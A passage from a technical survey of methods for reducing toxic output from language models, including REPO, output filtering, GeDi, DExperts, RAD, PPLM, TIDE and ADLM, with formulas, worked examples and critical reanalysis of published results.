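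Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues tried to remove the features with a method called REPO. A small discriminator attached to the last block predicts from each token's hidden state whether the text is toxic. The model learns to make toxic and non-toxic text indistinguishable to the discriminator, while a penalty keeps its predictions on non-toxic text close to the original ones. On RealToxicityPrompts, REPO lowered Gemma 2B's average toxicity from 0.49 to 0.22, compared with 0.24 for DPO.

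The advantage is small under normal use, but it grew when the researchers tried to bring the toxicity back, for example by fine-tuning the models again. Some toxicity still returned in GPT-2 medium, so the erasure was incomplete. Robustness to such attempts matters most to developers who publish their weights, because anyone can then retrain the model.

### Choosing among finished answers

An output filter scores each finished answer with a classifier and either shows it or has the model generate another. After a set number of failures, it shows a stock refusal. In a variant called reranking, the model always generates several answers and the program shows the one with the best score.

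Filtering works well when most of the possible answers are harmless. Suppose that 4% of answers to a prompt are toxic, and that the classifier catches 90% of toxic answers and wrongly rejects 5% of harmless ones. About 0.4% of the answers that pass are then toxic. But if 90% of the answers to a prompt are toxic, about 49% of those that pass the same filter are toxic. Drawing more answers doesn't fix this, because the classifier misses the same kinds of text each time. It's safer to refuse such prompts after the first few rejections.

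The results of reranking also depend on the scoring criteria. In *Detoxification for LLM*, choosing the best of three rewrites, with equal weight on low toxicity and similarity, produced a trained model with a toxicity probability of 0.28, compared with 0.26 for a single rewrite without ranking. The ranking improved similarity but slightly increased toxicity.

Output checks suit customers of a closed model and products that can wait for a complete answer. They are awkward for a chat service that displays words as the model produces them, since the user may have read an insult before the classifier can check the whole sentence.

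### What chat models rely on in 2026

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests, uses classifiers alongside them, and looks for misuse afterwards. It has also released gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of open models that classify content against a written policy, and recommends them for that task rather than for conversation with users.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how the model handles difficult conversations in several categories of harm. The main measure is how often the model's response and actions comply with OpenAI's safety policies. OpenAI explained in the card for GPT-5.6 that models had come close to the top score on its older tests, so it built this one around conversations that earlier models handled badly. The error rates are therefore much higher than in ordinary use. The test leaves out the surrounding classifiers, so it measures the trained model alone.

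OpenAI reports that Astra matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol across these safety tests and was less likely to refuse harmless requests. Its score for hateful content was slightly lower than Sol's on requests that combine images and text, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

None of these scores can be converted into a toxicity probability. A polite reply that helps someone harass a colleague breaks the policy but might score close to 0 on Perspective, while a reply that helps a user edit angry dialogue in a novel may comply with the policy and score well above 0.5.

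## Guiding each word with extra language models

A smaller auxiliary model can guide a base model away from toxic text without changing it. At each step, the auxiliary model scores the candidate tokens by how likely they are to lead to toxic text, and the program uses these scores to adjust the base model's logits before sampling. This needs access to the base model's logits but not its weights, which preference training requires. It also acts while the model is writing, whereas an output filter can act only on a finished answer. A developer can reuse the auxiliary model with any base model that has the same vocabulary.

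### GeDi: one model with two tags

In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned GPT-2 medium on comments from a Jigsaw competition, tagged as toxic or non-toxic. This is attribute conditioning, but they used the resulting model only as a classifier to guide the text written by GPT-2 XL, which has more than four times as many weights.

The tagged model gives every token two probabilities, one under each tag. Bayes' rule converts these into the probability that the text is non-toxic. If c is the non-toxic tag, c̄ is the toxic tag, and both are equally likely beforehand, then

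P(c | x₁…x_t) = P(x₁…x_t | c) / [P(x₁…x_t | c) + P(x₁…x_t | c̄)]

Suppose that the text so far is equally likely under both tags. If the next token "idiot" has a probability of 1% under the non-toxic tag and 9% under the toxic tag, the text with "idiot" added has a probability of 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.1 of being non-toxic. A token with probabilities of 3% and 2% would give 0.6. GeDi multiplies the base model's probability for each token by this value, raised to a power ω that sets the strength:

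P_new(x_t) ∝ P_base(x_t) × P(c | x₁…x_t)^ω

Setting ω to 1 makes "idiot" six times less likely relative to the other token, and setting it to 2 makes it 36 times less likely. GeDi also removes the candidates most likely to be toxic, but keeps enough candidates to cover a minimum share of the total probability.

The calculation takes little compute because a language model gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary in a single pass. Two passes through the small model, one per tag, are therefore enough to classify every possible next token, while an ordinary classifier would need a separate pass for each token.

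Models trained only to predict text tend to be mediocre classifiers, so Krause and colleagues used a mixed loss, λL_g + (1 − λ)L_d. L_g is the usual loss for predicting the next token under the correct tag, and L_d penalises the model for assigning a text to the wrong tag. They set λ to 0.6 for their main detoxification model.

### DExperts: an expert and an anti-expert

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, replaced the two tags with two separate models. They fine-tuned the expert on about 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half the annotators had marked as toxic. If z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, the new logits are

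z_new = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

This is the same as multiplying each token's probability by (P⁺/P⁻)^α and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Before this step, DExperts applies nucleus sampling using only the base model's probabilities, so the experts can't reintroduce a token that has been removed. UniDetox uses a similar contrast to create training text instead of applying it during generation.

The following example uses invented logits for three possible continuations of "My neighbour is a complete".

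| Token | Base logit | Expert logit | Anti-expert logit | Probability before | Probability at α = 1 | Probability at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stranger | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| mystery | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| idiot | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

For "idiot", the expert's logit minus the anti-expert's is −1.5, so the base logit of 2.0 falls to 0.5 at α = 1 and to −1.0 at α = 2. The logit of "stranger" rises to 2.0 at α = 1 and to 2.5 at α = 2. "Mystery" is rare in both sets of comments, so its expert and anti-expert logits cancel out and its base logit doesn't change.

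The expert would be bad at generating clean text by itself. In the example, it assigns "idiot" a probability of 45%, the same as "stranger". DExperts suppresses "idiot" because the anti-expert's logit for it is much higher. At α = 2, one token has 86% of the probability, so the text becomes more predictable as well as less toxic.

### FUDGE and RAD: a score for each candidate

A classifier can also score each candidate directly, by reading the text with that token added. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, did this for the 200 likeliest tokens at each step, using the rule

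P(x_t | x₁…x_{t−1}, a) ∝ P(x_t | x₁…x_{t−1}) × P(a | x₁…x_t)

where a is the desired attribute. They trained the classifier on every possible beginning of each training text, always with the label of the complete text. It therefore estimates whether the text will have the attribute once it is finished. In one of their tests, a model had to complete a couplet with a ten-syllable line that rhymed with "fear". After seven syllables it could have written "clear", but it wrote "pretty" first, so that "clear" fell on the tenth syllable. Looking ahead in this way should help with toxicity too, since a harmless phrase can often lead to an insult. But Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on poetry, topics and formality, not on toxicity.

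Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, applied a similar method, RAD, to toxicity. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on 2 million comments to predict a reward between 0 and 1, with higher values for less toxic text. The training loss covers every beginning of a comment but gives more weight to longer ones, which reveal more about the whole. During generation, RAD takes the k likeliest tokens, computes the reward ρ for the text with each one added, and samples from

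softmax(z + βρ)

A difference in reward of 0.1 between two candidates changes their relative odds by a factor of e^(0.1β), which is 2.7 when β is 10 and about 150 when β is 50.

RAD's reward model reads only from left to right, like the base model, so RAD can cache the earlier text and process only the new candidates. A classifier that reads in both directions would have to process the whole text again for every candidate. RAD still needs k passes through the reward model for each token it generates, where k is typically 20 or 50.

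### Scoring all the candidates at once

Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, reduced this to a single pass. Their variant computes one hidden state h for the existing text and combines it with the stored vector e(v) of each candidate token v:

reward(v) = h · w + h · W e(v)

The vector w and the matrix W are learned. The first term estimates the reward of the existing text, and the second estimates how much adding token v would change that reward. The first term is the same for every candidate token, so it cancels in the softmax and only the second affects the choice.

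This shortcut limits what the reward model can represent. Its rewards can be arranged in a table with a row for every possible text and a column for every token. Because the variant uses vectors of 768 numbers, its table can have a rank of at most 768, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of the same 768 patterns. The original RAD has no such limit because it runs each candidate through all its layers. The limit could matter for a rule that depends on exact combinations, such as a long list of forbidden pairs of first and last names. For toxicity, however, Troshin and colleagues found that the original RAD's table also had a rank below 768, so RAD wasn't using the extra flexibility.

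One version of the variant was trained to imitate the original RAD's rewards, and another was trained on the human labels. When guiding GPT-2 Large with 20 candidates per step, the imitating version reached a toxicity probability of 0.019 at a perplexity of 12.7, while the original reached 0.014 at 12.1. The version trained on labels did about as well at moderate strength, but at the highest setting its perplexity rose to 45.8, compared with 19.1 for the original.

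### Results on GPT-2 from 2020 to 2023

Krause and colleagues had people rate 100 texts per model. GeDi lowered average toxicity from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 3, and average language quality rose from 3.23 to 3.44 out of 4. Their prompts came from the same collection of online comments as the training data, so the test didn't measure how GeDi affects other kinds of writing.

Liu and colleagues ran a larger comparison on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, generating 25 continuations per prompt with GPT-2 Large as the base model. They set α to 2 and measured perplexity with GPT-2 XL.

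| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct three-word sequences, relative to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 Large | 0.52 | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.46 | 40.6 | 0.86 |
| DAPT | 0.36 | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.22 | 60.0 | 0.83 |
| DExperts without the expert | 0.19 | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| DExperts | 0.13 | 32.4 | 0.84 |

The non-toxic expert barely reduced toxicity when used alone to generate text. Replacing the expert's logits with the base model's in the combined method still achieved most of the reduction. The anti-expert evidently matters most for reducing toxicity, while the expert mainly preserves fluency and variety.

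The anti-expert also needs little data. With about 650 comments to train each of its two expert models, DExperts already matched GeDi's maximum toxicity. It also cut toxicity probability from 0.52 to 0.11 on OpenAI's GPT-3 Ada, a closed model whose interface returned the probabilities of the top 100 tokens.

Human raters who compared single continuations from each model also chose DExperts as less toxic more often than GPT-2, by 10 percentage points, and found no difference in fluency. The gap looks modest compared with the differences in the table, but most single continuations from either model are harmless, so many pairs had no toxic text to detect.

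Deng and Raffel rescored the older methods' texts with the 2023 version of Perspective. Rescoring lowered GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability from 0.52 to 0.26 and DExperts' from 0.13 to 0.02. With 20 candidates per step, RAD reached 0.014 at β = 50 and 0.005 at β = 100.

RAD's advantage in fluency is less certain. Deng and Raffel report a perplexity of 13.1 for RAD at β = 50, compared with 32.4 for DExperts and 11.3 for unmodified GPT-2. The DExperts figure comes from Liu and colleagues, who measured 25.5 for the unmodified model. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a training method, listed the 11.3 baseline beside the old DExperts figure. Deng and Raffel reused both numbers, so the DExperts perplexity in their table isn't comparable with the other two.

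The sampling also differed. RAD drew from the 20 most likely tokens, which lowers perplexity regardless of steering. Sampling from 50 tokens instead raised RAD's perplexity from 12.5 to 16.9 at the weakest setting. Troshin and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running DExperts and their own variant of RAD on 1,000 prompts with the same sampling. The RAD variant still produced more fluent text at the same level of toxicity. RAD's fluency advantage is therefore probably real, but smaller than the perplexities of 13.1 and 32.4 suggest.

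Like ADLM, all three methods were trained on Jigsaw's comments, and Jigsaw's classifier scored them in the larger tests. Troshin and colleagues repeated their test with an open classifier and found much the same relationship between RAD and their variant.

### The 2026 replication of DExperts

In May 2026, Surana and colleagues published a replication that used the original experts with the smallest GPT-2. On their subset of RealToxicityPrompts, DExperts lowered the share of toxic continuations from 4.2% to zero, though generation took about ten times as long.

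Surana and colleagues then tested DExperts on ToxiGen, which they describe as 274,000 machine-generated statements that express prejudice against 13 minority groups without slurs or swearing. A typical statement presents a stereotype about a group's attitude to education as fact. When they used the beginnings of these statements as prompts, 98.5% of the continuations scored below 0.5 for toxicity. They interpret the drop from 100% to 98.5% as a sign that DExperts is less robust to implicit hate than to explicit hate.

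The results don't establish such a gap. Surana and colleagues say that three people divided the prompts among themselves, but they give no sample size for either test. Without a sample size, a result of zero doesn't put an upper limit on the true rate. They also didn't run unmodified GPT-2 on ToxiGen, so we can't tell how much DExperts reduced toxicity there. Its 1.5% rate would be a 90% reduction if GPT-2's rate were 15%, but no reduction if GPT-2's rate were also 1.5%.

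*Detoxification for LLM* reports a toxicity probability of 0.54 for unmodified GPT-2 XL on ToxiGen, over 25 continuations per prompt, which allows a rough guess at the missing baseline. If every prompt carried the same risk, each continuation would have a 3.1% chance of being toxic. If the risks differed, the average would be higher. DExperts therefore probably reduced toxicity on ToxiGen, perhaps by half or more. The guess is rough because *Detoxification for LLM* used a larger model and scored the texts with Detoxify instead of Perspective.

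Two differences between the tests make the comparison less reliable. The ToxiGen continuations could run to 30 tokens instead of 20, which gave the model more chances to produce something toxic. Surana and colleagues also list a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, for DExperts but not for the unmodified model. Some of the reduction on RealToxicityPrompts may come from that penalty.

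The scorer is a bigger problem because Perspective often misses politely worded hate, as Surana and colleagues acknowledge. The true share of hateful continuations could therefore be well above 1.5%. The failures it did catch included stereotypes presented as statistics and compliments that implied an insult. Surana and colleagues suggest that the anti-expert gave such sentences no special weight because it had learned mostly from openly abusive comments, and they propose training one on implicit hate. This would be easy to try, since a few hundred examples were enough for open abuse, although subtler hate may need more data.

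### Style, vocabulary and repetition

An auxiliary model learns the style of its training text along with the attribute. Online comments are short, informal and argumentative, so a model trained on them can pull other writing in that direction. The clearest evidence comes from experiments on sentiment. Krause and colleagues trained tagged models on film reviews and had them continue the openings of book chapters. Readers thought 55% to 65% of the results resembled film reviews. When the same models guided GPT-2 XL instead of writing the text themselves, the share was 2% to 16%, compared with 3% for GPT-2 XL alone.

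Guidance mostly avoids the problem because both sides of the contrast share a style, which cancels out, as "mystery" did in the example. This works only if the toxic and non-toxic texts come from the same kind of source. DExperts therefore needs an expert whose output reads like the comments. Without one, the method steers away from everything typical of the toxic comments, including their ordinary vocabulary, which reduces both fluency and variety.

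GeDi, DExperts and FUDGE also need the guiding models to share the main model's vocabulary, because they combine scores token by token. If token 500 is "cat" in one model and "ing" in the other, their scores can't be meaningfully combined. RAD can avoid this requirement by converting each candidate back into text for the reward model, but it seems to lose accuracy. Deng and Raffel used their GPT-2 reward model to guide LLaMA, Meta's 2023 model, which divides words differently. With β at 50, toxicity probability fell only from 0.22 to 0.11 in the largest LLaMA, whereas it had fallen from 0.26 to 0.014 in GPT-2 Large. They suspect that the unfamiliar word fragments distorted the rewards.

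Later results fit that explanation. Troshin and colleagues used RAD to guide Llama 2 with a reward model based on TinyLlama, which shares Llama 2's vocabulary, and the toxicity probability was 0.01 at the same β. Their reward model was also larger, so the vocabulary may not explain the whole improvement. Deng and Raffel recommend building the reward model from a smaller model in the base model's family.

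Developers can compensate for a weak signal by raising the guidance strength, but that concentrates the probability on a few safe tokens and the text starts to repeat itself. Surana and colleagues noticed this in early trials of DExperts, so they lowered α from 2 to 1.5 and added the repetition penalty. With the largest LLaMA model, RAD needed a β of 500 to reduce toxicity probability to 0.02. At that setting, perplexity rose from 10.4 to 28.6, and the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.80 to 0.70.

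Moderate values of β barely reduce toxicity for some of the worst prompts. In one example from Troshin and colleagues, the prompt is a news sentence that breaks off after the words "If I" in an attacker's text message. With β at 50, the most toxic of 25 continuations was still a death threat, with a toxicity score of 0.89. Raising β to 300 lowered the highest score to 0.24, but across the whole test it also raised the perplexity of the version trained to imitate RAD from 12.0 to 24.5.

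## Perturbing the model's internal state or input during generation

Perturbation methods also intervene while the model generates text, but they don't need a second language model to rate candidate tokens. They use a toxicity scorer to search for a small change to the model's cache or input vectors that makes the output less toxic, and they leave the model's weights unchanged. The drawback is that they have to repeat the search for every new token or prompt.

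### How PPLM edits the cache

PPLM finds its perturbation by following the gradient of a small discriminator. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 medium in *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019). Their toxicity discriminator, trained on comments from a Jigsaw competition, averages the final hidden states of a text and applies a single layer with about 1,000 weights per label.

To choose one token, the program goes through these steps:

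1. It runs the model on the newest token, using the cached keys and values H, and gets the probabilities of the next token.
2. It looks one token ahead. A gradient can't pass through a random choice, so instead of sampling a token, the program averages the input vectors of the whole vocabulary, weighted by probability, and runs the model on the result.
3. The discriminator scores the hidden states, including the new one.
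4. A backward pass calculates how a small change to each cached key and value would affect the score, and the program adjusts them all slightly.
5. The program repeats steps 1 to 4, for a total of ten rounds in the toxicity experiments.
6. It runs the model with the altered cache and samples the next token.

If ΔH is the total change to the cache, starting at zero, each round applies the update

ΔH ← ΔH + α ∇J / ‖∇J‖

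J = log P(non-toxic | H + ΔH) − 0.01 × KL

The gradient is divided by its length, so α alone sets the size of the step, which was 0.02 for detoxification. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new next-token probabilities are from the original ones. Subtracting it discourages changes that would make the model produce text it normally wouldn't.

A second safeguard combines the original and altered probabilities just before sampling. If p is a token's original probability and p̃ is its probability with the altered cache, the program samples the token with probability proportional to p̃^0.9 × p^0.1. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the altered cache has cut the probability of an insult from 50% to 1%. The mixture raises it to about 1.6%.

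Without such limits, the search finds text that scores well but makes no sense. Dathathri and colleagues show this using a list of science words instead of the discriminator and the prompt "The potato". At a step size of 0.02, GPT-2 generated text about a study of the genes behind the potato's taste. At 0.1, it repeated the word "experiment" until the end of the text.

Ordinary generation takes one forward pass per token. In PPLM, each round takes two forward passes, one of them for the look-ahead, and a backward pass through both. Ten rounds need about 20 forward and 10 backward passes for a single token, so a 20-token continuation needs about 400 forward and 200 backward passes. The rounds must run in sequence because each starts from the cache that the previous one produced. Liu and colleagues found PPLM about 100 times slower than GeDi or DExperts.

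### PPLM compared with drawing more samples

Dathathri and colleagues tested PPLM on ten adversarial triggers, nonsense strings optimised to make GPT-2 write racist text. Four volunteers labelled 318 of 500 texts (63.6%) toxic without PPLM and 23 of 500 (4.6%) toxic with it. On three ordinary prompts that each named an ethnic or religious group, the number of toxic texts fell from 15 of 150 to 10 of 150, a difference that could easily be chance.

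A much simpler method might have done as well as PPLM on the triggers. If a program drew eight ordinary samples each time and always picked a non-toxic one when there was one, about 4.4% of its choices would still be toxic, given the toxic share for each of the ten triggers. A real classifier would make some mistakes, but drawing eight samples takes far less computation than PPLM.

The 2019 experiments compared PPLM with resampling, but only for attributes other than toxicity. Choosing the best of ten ordinary samples raised the share of texts on the requested topic from 11% to 16%, while PPLM raised it to 47%. In the sentiment test, resampling raised the share of texts with the requested sentiment from 19% to 42%, and PPLM raised it to 40%. PPLM also lowered the fluency rating in that test from 3.5 to 2.8 out of 5, while resampling didn't lower it. Dathathri and colleagues explain that resampling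 works better when the model already produces the desired kind of text fairly often. That should favour resampling for detoxification, since most prompts have plenty of harmless continuations.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, measured toxicity under both methods in a model with 1.4 billion weights. Their resampling program drew up to four continuations and stopped as soon as one scored below 0.01 on a toxicity classifier. If none did, it kept the one with the lowest score. They scored the results with Perspective, a separate classifier. The table gives toxicity probabilities over 25 continuations per prompt.

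| Method | Non-toxic prompts, 20 tokens | Toxic prompts, 20 tokens | Toxic prompts, up to 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| PPLM | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Best of up to four samples | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Both | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

Resampling did much better than PPLM, although it took at most four times as much computation as ordinary generation, while PPLM ran 15 rounds for every token. In the longer texts, adding PPLM to resampling made no difference.

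Part of the gap probably comes from the classifiers. The resampling program used BERT, a full language model fine-tuned to recognise toxicity, while PPLM used a single layer. But the wider choice of classifiers is also a practical advantage of resampling, which can use any scorer, including a remote service, whereas PPLM needs a differentiable one.

PPLM looked stronger in earlier tests by Gehman and colleagues, where it cut GPT-2's toxicity probability on toxic prompts from 0.88 to 0.49. Those tests used a different base model, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

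### TIDE's search without gradients

*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (ICML 2026) describes TIDE, a method that alters the prompt's input vectors and leaves the cache unchanged. TIDE needs no gradients from the model or the scorer, so it can directly use Perspective, which returns a score but no gradients.

Let X be the input vectors of the prompt and Φ(X) the toxicity score of the completion that the model writes for them. In each iteration, TIDE generates and scores a completion for X and for N copies of X with random noise added. It then estimates the direction in which toxicity rises:

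g = (1/N) Σ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] Uᵢ

Uᵢ is the noise for copy i, with an independent, normally distributed number for every entry of X, and μ sets its strength. TIDE then takes a step of fixed length η in the opposite direction:

X ← X − η g / ‖g‖

Suppose the completion for X scores 0.8 and the completions for two noisy copies score 0.6 and 0.9. The first copy lowered the score by 0.2, so the step moves X towards that copy's noise. The second raised it by 0.1, so the step also moves X away from that copy's noise, with half the weight. A copy that scores the same as the original has no effect.

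After the step, TIDE generates a completion for the new X and stops if the completion scores below 0.5. Otherwise it starts another iteration, up to ten in total. It also keeps X within about 78 degrees of its original direction, which is a loose limit.

On average, g is the gradient of a smoothed version of Φ, in which each point's score is the mean score of the noisy prompts around it. The paper calls TIDE a near-optimal way to steer through input vectors, assuming that Φ itself changes smoothly. That assumption is doubtful when the model nearly always picks the most likely token, because a tiny change in the input can change which word it picks and make the score jump.

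When the researchers converted the altered vectors back into tokens, they recovered the original prompt exactly, for every prompt and trial. TIDE therefore doesn't replace provocative words with milder ones. Each vector stays closest to its own token but moves to a position that the model never received in training, so the model might interpret the same words differently.

### TIDE's results

The main test used GPT-2 Large and the 1,199 challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with three completions of 20 tokens per prompt. TIDE reduced the toxicity probability, which the paper calls the toxic rate, from 0.639 to 0.003 in an average of 3.17 iterations. Perplexity rose from 4.1 to 5.5, which indicates somewhat less fluent text. With Llama 3.1 8B, the toxic rate fell from 0.617 to 0.060 in about the same number of iterations.

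TIDE always alters the prompt at least once before it checks whether the text is acceptable. On BOLD, a set of 23,679 prompts, GPT-2 Large produced a toxic completion in three tries for only 1.4% of prompts. TIDE still altered every prompt and generated at least nine completions for each. Scoring the original completion first would have avoided nearly all of that work.

These experiments used a temperature of 0.1, which makes generation almost deterministic. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, the first has a probability of 98% at 0.1. Scores vary more between completions at a temperature of 1, so TIDE averaged each score over eight completions. With this averaging, it reduced the toxic rate over 25 completions per prompt from 0.991 to 0.000, while perplexity rose from 7.7 to 14.0.

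A rate of exactly zero is suspicious because TIDE stops when the average score of eight completions falls below 0.5, and a group averaging 0.4 can easily include some above 0.5. If the 25 completions had been fresh samples from the altered prompts, a few of the roughly 30,000 texts should have crossed the threshold. More likely, the test counted only completions that had already passed TIDE's own check.

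### Stopping on the scorer that judges the result

Even with fresh samples, the comparison would favour TIDE because Perspective's scores are used both to stop its search and to calculate the toxic rate. If Perspective mistakenly gives a threatening completion a score of 0.3, TIDE stops there and the test counts the prompt as a success, whereas a correct score of 0.8 would have kept the search going. The search therefore tends to end on texts whose toxicity Perspective underestimates. The competing methods don't use Perspective's scores while generating text.

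The paper acknowledges this advantage and reports the results of rescoring the same texts with Detoxify. On GPT-2 Large, TIDE's average maximum toxicity was 0.156 when scored with Perspective, against 0.209 for RAD at a similar perplexity. With Detoxify, the figures were 0.114 and 0.121. TIDE's lead shrank from 25% to 6%, which suggests that much of it came from access to the test scorer. On Qwen3 4B, however, TIDE kept a large lead, at 0.091 against 0.237.

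TIDE's low Detoxify scores show that its texts are much less toxic than the base model's, which scored similarly under both classifiers. They don't confirm the toxic rate of 0.003, because the paper reports only the average maximum score for Detoxify. That average, 0.114, is compatible with anywhere from none to about 23% of prompts reaching 0.5. Detoxify was also trained on Jigsaw's data, so it may make some of the same mistakes as Perspective.

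### Comparing TIDE with resampling

Each iteration of TIDE requires N + 1 completions, where N is the number of noisy copies. Three iterations therefore require 51 completions with the 16 copies used for Llama, and about 27 with the eight used for GPT-2 Large. A fair test of the search would compare it with generating 51 or 27 ordinary samples and keeping the least toxic one according to the same scorer.

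The result would depend on the share q of a prompt's ordinary continuations that are toxic. If n samples are independent, the probability that all of them are toxic is qⁿ.

| Share of toxic continuations | All 4 samples toxic | All 27 samples toxic | All 51 samples toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| 80% | 41% | 0.2% | below 0.01% |
| 90% | 66% | 6% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 81% | 25% | 7% |
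| 99% | 96% | 76% | 60% |

Even if 80% of the continuations of every prompt were toxic, keeping the least toxic of 27 would fail only about 0.2% of the time, close to TIDE's 0.3%. The base model's average score on these prompts was about 0.5, so the toxic share is probably below 80% for many of them. Resampling would struggle only where nearly every continuation is toxic.

The calculation doesn't apply at a temperature of 0.1, where most of the 27 samples would be identical. Resampling would require a higher temperature, which reduces fluency somewhat. Unmodified GPT-2 Large had a perplexity of 7.7 at a temperature of 1, higher than TIDE's 5.5 at 0.1. TIDE may therefore have an advantage for products that need nearly deterministic output. At a temperature of 1, though, resampling would probably produce more fluent text too, since it returns ordinary text from the model and TIDE's perplexity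 was 14.0.

*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* doesn't include a resampling baseline. In the closest measurement, by Welbl and colleagues, four samples were enough to beat PPLM by a wide margin. That test used a different model and perturbation method, so it doesn't show how TIDE would compare with resampling.

TIDE's estimated direction also may not matter much. A 12-token prompt in GPT-2 Large consists of 15,360 numbers, and TIDE tries only eight random directions per iteration. Even for a smooth function, the estimate would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with the true gradient, making the two almost perpendicular. The researchers suggest that a rough direction is good enough for detoxification. In their tests with 1 to 128 noisy copies, more copies didn't reliably give better results, which is consistent with this explanation. But the same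 pattern would appear if almost any small change to the input gave the model another chance to write something harmless.

Two further baselines would help separate these explanations. One would replace g with a random direction of the same length and keep the stopping rule. The other would skip the step and return the least toxic completion among the noisy copies, which TIDE has already generated and scored. If either baseline matched TIDE, TIDE's benefit would come from trying many variations and checking them, and a developer could get much the same effect with an output filter. Resampling can also generate all its samples at once, whereas TIDE has to finish each iteration before starting the next.

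## Training a projection block with an attribute discriminator

PPLM follows the gradient of a toxicity discriminator for every token it generates. The Attribute-Discriminative Language Model (ADLM) needs a discriminator only during training, to help train one new transformer block. Kwak and colleagues posted the method in 2022 and published it in 2023 at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference. The new block sits between GPT-2's last block and its output layer. It processes the same hidden states in a toxic and a non-toxic mode, and the difference between the two results indicates which tokens to avoid.

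### The projection block

Kwak and colleagues start from the smallest GPT-2 and freeze its weights, including those of the output layer. They train only the new block, one vector for each attribute and the discriminator. A training text goes through these steps:

1. GPT-2 turns the text into its usual final hidden states, h.
2. The program looks up the vector for the text's label, z_a, and places it in front of h, as if it belonged to an extra first token.
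3. The new block, called the projection block, turns this sequence into new hidden states, h̄.
4. GPT-2's output layer turns h̄ into logits for the next token.
5. The discriminator averages h̄ over the whole text and applies a single layer to predict the label. (Averaging differs from adding up only by a factor of the text's length.)

In the paper's notation,

h = Transformer(x), h̄ = ProjB(h, z_a), o = Head(h̄), y = Disc(h̄)

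The projection block is an ordinary transformer block with attention and a feedforward network. Despite its name, it doesn't compute a linear-algebra projection. Attention runs from left to right, so every token can use the attribute vector that precedes it. The block adds about 7 million weights to GPT-2's 124 million.

Attribute conditioning also specifies which kind of text to write, but it does so with a tag in the text, which passes through every block. In ADLM, the attribute vector enters only after GPT-2 has processed the prompt, so GPT-2's 12 blocks run once per token, and only the projection block and the output layer run once for each attribute.

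### The three losses

Training minimises the sum of three terms:

L = L_LM + L_Disc + L_EWC

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token, except that the prediction also depends on the attribute a of the text:

L_LM = −Σ log P(x_t | x₁…x_{t−1}, a)

Every comment comes with the vector for its class, toxic or non-toxic, so the block learns to continue a text abusively when given the toxic vector and civilly when given the non-toxic one. Anyone who has the trained weights can also use the toxic vector to generate abusive text.

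L_Disc penalises the model when the discriminator assigns a low probability to the correct label:

L_Disc = −Σ log P(a | h̄)

A text adds 0.693 to this loss if the discriminator gives its correct label a probability of 0.5, and 0.105 if the probability is 0.9. The gradient flows through the discriminator into the projection block and pushes the hidden states of toxic and non-toxic texts apart. Kwak and colleagues call the result an attribute-discriminative latent space.

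The block receives the correct label as an input, and the discriminator has to recover the same label from the block's output. The block could therefore lower the discriminator loss by carrying a trace of the attribute vector through to h̄, regardless of the text. A low loss means that the two modes differ, but not that the block has learned to recognise toxic text. A larger difference between the modes can still help during generation if it changes the logits of abusive words and not just some part of the hidden state that the output layer ignores.

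### Elastic weight consolidation

Pushing the two modes apart could damage what the block has learned about language. The third term, L_EWC, limits this damage with elastic weight consolidation (EWC). Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) developed EWC in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* for models that learn one task after another. Such models tend to forget the old task because training on the new one overwrites the weights that the old task depended on.

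EWC adds a penalty for moving each weight θ_j away from its old value θ*_j:

L_EWC = Σ (λ/2) F_j (θ_j − θ*_j)²

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that tie each weight to its old position. λ scales the stiffness of all the springs, and F_j, the Fisher information of weight θ_j, sets how stiff that weight's spring is relative to the others. F_j is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the model's predictions with respect to θ_j, so it is large when a small change in the weight would alter the predictions a lot. Suppose λ is 0.1 and two weights, with Fisher information of 200 and 2, both move by 0.1. The first adds 0.1 to the loss and the second adds 0.001.

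The formula comes from Bayes' rule. Training on the old task gives a probability distribution over the weights, which can serve as the prior for the new task. This distribution is too complicated to compute, so EWC approximates it with a bell curve around θ* that is narrow for weights with high Fisher information. The negative logarithm of that curve equals the penalty with λ = 1, plus a constant.

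Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits, creating each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in the same new order. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. When every weight was held equally strongly to its earlier value, the network remembered more but couldn't learn the new task properly. EWC avoided both problems. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the work in a paper also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, and confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting but slightly slows the learning of new tasks.

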